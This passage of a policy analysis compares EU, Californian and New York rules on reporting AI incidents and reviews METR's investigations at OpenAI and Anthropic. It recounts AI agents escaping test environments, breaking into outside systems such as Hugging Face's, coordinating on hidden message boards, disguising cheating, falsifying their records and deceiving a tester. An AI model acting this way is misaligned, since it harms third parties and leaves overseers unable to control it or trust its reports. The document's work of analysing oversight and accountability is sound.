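| Trigger | Death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; breaches of fundamental rights; disruption of critical infrastructure; serious cybersecurity breaches | Death or injury after someone tampers with or steals a model, or after loss of control; harm from a catastrophic risk; a model deceiving its developer in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk |
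| Deadline | 2 to 15 days depending on the harm, and 5 for a cybersecurity breach | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger |
| Recipient | AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities | California's Office of Emergency Services, or an appropriate authority such as the police if people are in imminent danger |
| Tests inside a company | Within the code's wording, but lawyers dispute whether the Act applies | Partly: deception doesn't count if the test was designed to provoke it |
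| Separate entries for the model's behaviour and its set-up | No: one root-cause analysis covers the model's outputs, its inputs and failed safeguards | No: the nature and date of the incident, and whether it involved a frontier model |

New York's RAISE Act adopts California's definition of an incident, according to Sidhu and colleagues, so it has the same reporting trigger and the same exclusion for tests designed to provoke deception. An earlier version would have set the threshold at 100 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars of damage. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act in December 2025, her office announced a 72-hour reporting deadline and a new oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services.

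The European and Californian rules treat the summer's incidents very differently. The European code explicitly names cyberattacks. Under California's SB 53, only the deception clause is likely to apply, because nobody died or was hurt. Hundreds of OpenAI's agents tried to disguise their cheating, and the exclusion for tests of deception probably wouldn't have helped OpenAI, because ExploitGym was a test of hacking. It would still be debatable whether the agents had materially raised a catastrophic risk. Anthropic's models broke into real organisations, but Anthropic found no attempt by them to hide what they had done, so it probably had nothing to report to California. Mythos 5 deceived a volunteer programmer in AISI's test, but the clause covers only deception of the developer.

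The deadlines matter too. OpenAI's responders learned around 5 July that agents had taken control of the package server. Whether that was a serious cybersecurity breach is debatable, because the server was OpenAI's own. If it was, the code's five-day deadline would have fallen on 10 July, the day before agents began taking over parts of Hugging Face's systems. A 15-day deadline would have fallen on 20 July, a week after Hugging Face shut the agents out.

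Both deadlines start when the company discovers the incident. Anthropic didn't discover its January break-in until August, so for seven months it had nothing to report. A company that searches its records less thoroughly will have fewer incidents to disclose. The code addresses part of this problem. It commits companies to tracking relevant information before anything goes wrong, because evidence may be lost or overwritten by the time they notice an incident. OpenAI lost the agents' first message board this way when it rebuilt the server.

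The code's rules on explanations are also sensible. A company's first report must describe the harm, the chain of events and the model's involvement, but the root-cause analysis can come later. The company must update an unresolved case at least every four weeks and file a final report within 60 days of resolving it. On that schedule, Anthropic could have reported its break-ins in July without committing itself to an account of what its models had believed. The root-cause analysis is the weak point, because it concerns what led the model to produce its outputs. A human decision to let a run continue after an alert, like OpenAI's on 27 June, has no obvious place in that analysis, although a conscientious company could include it in the chain of events.

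### The EU's inquiries and the research exemption

The AI Office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August. It can demand documents, evaluate models and request access to them, according to The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday*. The article put the responsible unit's staff at 36. Later that month, the Commission took its first regulatory step under the Act by sending information requests to more than 30 AI companies (Borak, 2026, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*).

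In October, *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. According to *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026), both companies had volunteered documents that the AI Office judged insufficient. Among other things, the office wanted to know whether companies run their models in environments that the models can't break out of.

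The Commission could open formal proceedings in December or January, according to a Bloomberg report summarised in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). A Commission spokesperson would confirm only that it was assessing the companies' replies. The Act allows fines of up to 3% of yearly sales.

It isn't clear that the Act applies. It exempts "research, testing and development" on models not yet on the market, and Anthropic's incidents all happened in pre-release evaluations. Barry Scannell, a technology lawyer at William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply" to such work, as Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) recounts. An unnamed Commission official replied that the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes its test and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. The Commission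 compares this to a virus escaping from a laboratory.

The comparison is a good argument for having such a rule, but a weaker argument that the Act already contains it. MLex (2026) notes that the exemption excludes testing in the real world. An agent on a stranger's server is in the real world, but nobody planned a test there. Read literally, the wording could have an odd result, because a company that deliberately connected its agents to the internet, as AISI did, might lose the exemption while a company whose agents broke out might keep it.

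The Commission also told MLex that internal use of a model might count as placing it on the market. The Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) gives this view some support. A model counts as on the market if its maker builds it into a system and puts that system into service, and the exception for purely internal use doesn't apply to models with systemic risk. These rules could cover a model that a company's staff use in their daily work. They are harder to apply to a model the company is only testing.

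Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green lawmaker who helped negotiate the Act, wants the Commission to settle the question, and told MLex that deciding case by case is "not enough for legal certainty". He thinks the Act needs updating if the exemption does cover escapes. Bloomberg's sources suggested that the Commission could instead treat the incidents as a failure to assess risks during internal research. The case would then be about the company's precautions, so the Commission could pursue it without first deciding whether an escaped agent has entered the market.

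The US Federal Trade Commission also sent both companies legal demands for documents about safety incidents on 14 October, according to an Axios report that Bot Mutiny cites. A non-profit has sued OpenAI under California's computer crime law, and OpenAI calls the case completely without merit. Regulators and courts can compel a company to produce records, which the outside researchers who studied the transcripts could not do.

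### Six days at OpenAI

According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR proposed in late July that independent researchers should lead or closely review investigations of the worst AI incidents, work that could take weeks or months. At OpenAI, METR got only some of the access it had asked for. It got transcripts and interviews but could not run the main model, and the training was outside its scope.

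METR sent two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood. They spent six days on OpenAI's premises over three visits, instead of the planned two days, and spoke in some depth with nine of its researchers. For the first two visits they had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. They couldn't tell from this sample how many agents used the message board without joining the attack. After the investigators wrote about the gaps in their data, OpenAI invited them back and supplied 1,196 transcripts, chosen because the agents had used the board. OpenAI deserves credit for this, but it was not obliged to do so.

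OpenAI set the investigation period as 26 June to 13 July, which left out the message boards that agents had built during training since May and what happened after Hugging Face shut the agents out. According to OpenAI, by 19 July agents had gained administrator rights over the computers that ran the package server, which would have made it fairly easy for them to edit or delete old messages. METR's copy of the messages dates from 20 July. METR thought it unlikely that agents had altered the copy in any important way, but it had no transcripts from those last days and couldn't check.

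The agreement also listed seven questions: which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did, why they did it, whether they hid it, how they worked together, and whether the test itself had contributed. OpenAI proposed the last question. The investigators were not to assess OpenAI's safeguards, internal investigation or planned fixes, or how the behaviour had arisen in training.

These limits affected the framing of the incident before the report was written. An investigation confined almost entirely to the agents will produce an account in which the agents are the main actors, whatever the investigators think of the company's management. The account of the missed warnings came from OpenAI. METR had not seen OpenAI's report before publication and had no mandate to confirm it. The public therefore has an outside check on what the agents did, but only the company's own account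 of much of what its staff did.

OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from METR's report. METR's private version contained more than 100 verbatim extracts from the agents' reasoning. OpenAI allowed 30 in the public version, and METR paraphrased others. METR stated that OpenAI had removed nothing else important to the report's conclusions, except where the report noted otherwise. That is reassuring, but readers cannot verify it themselves.

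METR accepted no payment, but it used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models to analyse the transcripts. The EU code defines an independent external party as one that has no financial, operational or management dependence on the company and reaches its conclusions free from the company's control. By that standard the free access seems a minor problem, since METR used it to do the work and did not receive it as income. METR's need for future invitations is a more serious problem. METR wrote in a footnote that it had been "consciously aware" that its work might discourage companies from inviting outsiders to investigate later incidents. It said this had affected its judgement calls in drafting, editing and redaction, but it stood by its substantive conclusions.

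The published report still contradicted OpenAI's first explanation of the agents' motives and described agents falsifying their own records. But judgement calls about drafting include what to put first and how strongly to word it, and both affect the framing. METR disclosed this pressure, so readers can allow for it, although they can't tell how much it changed the report.

### Wider access at Anthropic, and a withheld part of the evidence

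Anthropic gave METR broader terms in September. The investigation would run for eight weeks, with an option to extend, and METR could read transcripts from outside the period of the incidents. Anthropic's employees could share confidential information. These terms would let METR ask whether the break-ins belonged to a wider pattern, a question that was out of scope at OpenAI.

The arrangement was useful before METR found anything, because Anthropic's staff discovered the fourth incident while preparing the transcripts for METR. People have a good reason to check that files are complete when they know someone else will read them.

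In October METR assessed a different Anthropic document in its *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic had claimed that, as of July 2026, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low. METR's best guess was that this was right, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause such harm, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. It called the risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and wasn't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

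METR had also seen examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version. These led METR to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Someone who read only the published report would therefore have formed too favourable a view of the monitoring, even if every sentence in the report was accurate. METR could warn the public about this because it had seen the examples, but outsiders who haven't seen them can't judge how much weaker the monitoring was or whether METR interpreted the examples correctly.

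If safeguards keep the risk low, it may stay low as models improve, but if it is low because current models have limited capability, the conclusion could be out of date with the next model.

### Confidential reports or public ones

The best argument for confidentiality is that people report more when a report can't easily hurt them, as pilots have done through NASA since 1976. Parts of the new AI rules are based on the same reasoning. Under the EU code, reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. California's SB 53, as published on Counsel Stack, exempts incident reports from the state's public records law and requires officials to weigh trade secrets and security before passing a report to other parts of government.

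Recent events give companies some reason to keep quiet. OpenAI and Anthropic published long accounts of their failures, volunteered documents to the AI Office and now face possible fines. A competitor that had found similar break-ins in its records and told nobody would have avoided this, at least until a victim traced the attack. According to Bot Mutiny's summary of the Euronews report, the EU's scientific advisers have raised the concern that many incidents go unreported.

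The events of July are a strong argument for making incidents public. OpenAI's public announcement prompted Anthropic to search its own records. If OpenAI had sent a confidential report to a regulator instead, three break-ins at other organisations might have stayed undiscovered for months. Publication also lets outsiders check a company's conclusions. Anthropic released the full transcript of Mythos 5's attack so that others could build on its analysis, and anyone who doubts the diagnosis of biased reasoning can read what the model wrote.

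NASA can publish hazards without exposing pilots because its reports are anonymous. That would be difficult to do for frontier AI developers, because there are only a few of them and many thousands of pilots. From January 2027 California must publish anonymised annual reports of critical safety incidents, according to Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models*. An entry about agents that met on a package server and attacked a site hosting AI models would identify OpenAI. Removing enough detail to prevent that would also remove most of what another company's engineers could use.

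NASA's system mainly protects individuals, too. A closer equivalent in AI would let the engineer who saw the message board in May tell somebody outside OpenAI without risking their job. SB 53 goes part of the way, because members of the public, as well as developers, can report critical safety incidents to the state, according to the official digest on Plural Policy. The experts who led the drafting of the EU code's safety chapter recommended that the AI Office set up its own whistleblower channel that allows anonymous communication.

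In aviation, NASA collects confidential reports and the NTSB conducts public accident investigations. AI regulators could divide incidents in a similar way, based on whether an agent got into somebody else's system. If the sandbox stopped an attempted escape, the company could report it confidentially and would have less to fear from doing so. A break-in at an outside organisation would lead to a public investigation, since the victims have a claim to know what happened and the developer shouldn't be the only one to explain it.

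### The case for a standing investigator

The NTSB can investigate an airline without an invitation, and the airline doesn't decide which period it may examine. The NTSB also can't fine anyone, which gives witnesses one less reason to withhold information. An equivalent body for AI could have asked OpenAI about both the agents and the unanswered warnings in the same investigation, without worrying about whether it would be invited back.

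Such a body could also compare companies, whereas a company investigating itself can't easily tell whether a problem is peculiar to its own training or shared across the industry. METR notes that agents from other developers have reportedly built improvised message boards as well, and its Frontier Risk Report in May described 44 incidents across several companies in which agents acted against their users' intentions. A government body is not automatically independent either, since in AISI's incident, AISI designed the tests, misjudged the risk and then wrote the main account.

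There are serious practical objections to a public investigator. Few people can do this work, and most of them work for the AI companies or depend on access to them. The chairs of the EU code's safety chapter wanted the AI Office's safety unit to grow to 100 staff, but 36 people reportedly held its new powers in August. The incidents are also so large that investigating them takes a lot of computing. METR used $400,000 of computing in six days to investigate about one week of activity, and it could read the transcripts that quickly only because OpenAI raised the normal limits on the use of its models. A public investigator would need comparable computing of its own, secure enough to hold the training secrets that companies most want to protect.

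Companies also reasonably worry that a compulsory investigation would make their staff more guarded. METR found OpenAI's researchers forthcoming, perhaps partly because the work was voluntary. Legal protection for what witnesses say could reduce the problem, as use immunity does for pilots, but employees would still know that their employer might read the final report.

A voluntary arrangement can't settle some of the most important questions. After the attack, OpenAI had good security reasons to shut down and encrypt the persistent model, but doing so also prevented replay experiments like those that changed Anthropic's diagnosis. If OpenAI has kept the encrypted copy, an investigator with the power to order its use could still run such experiments.
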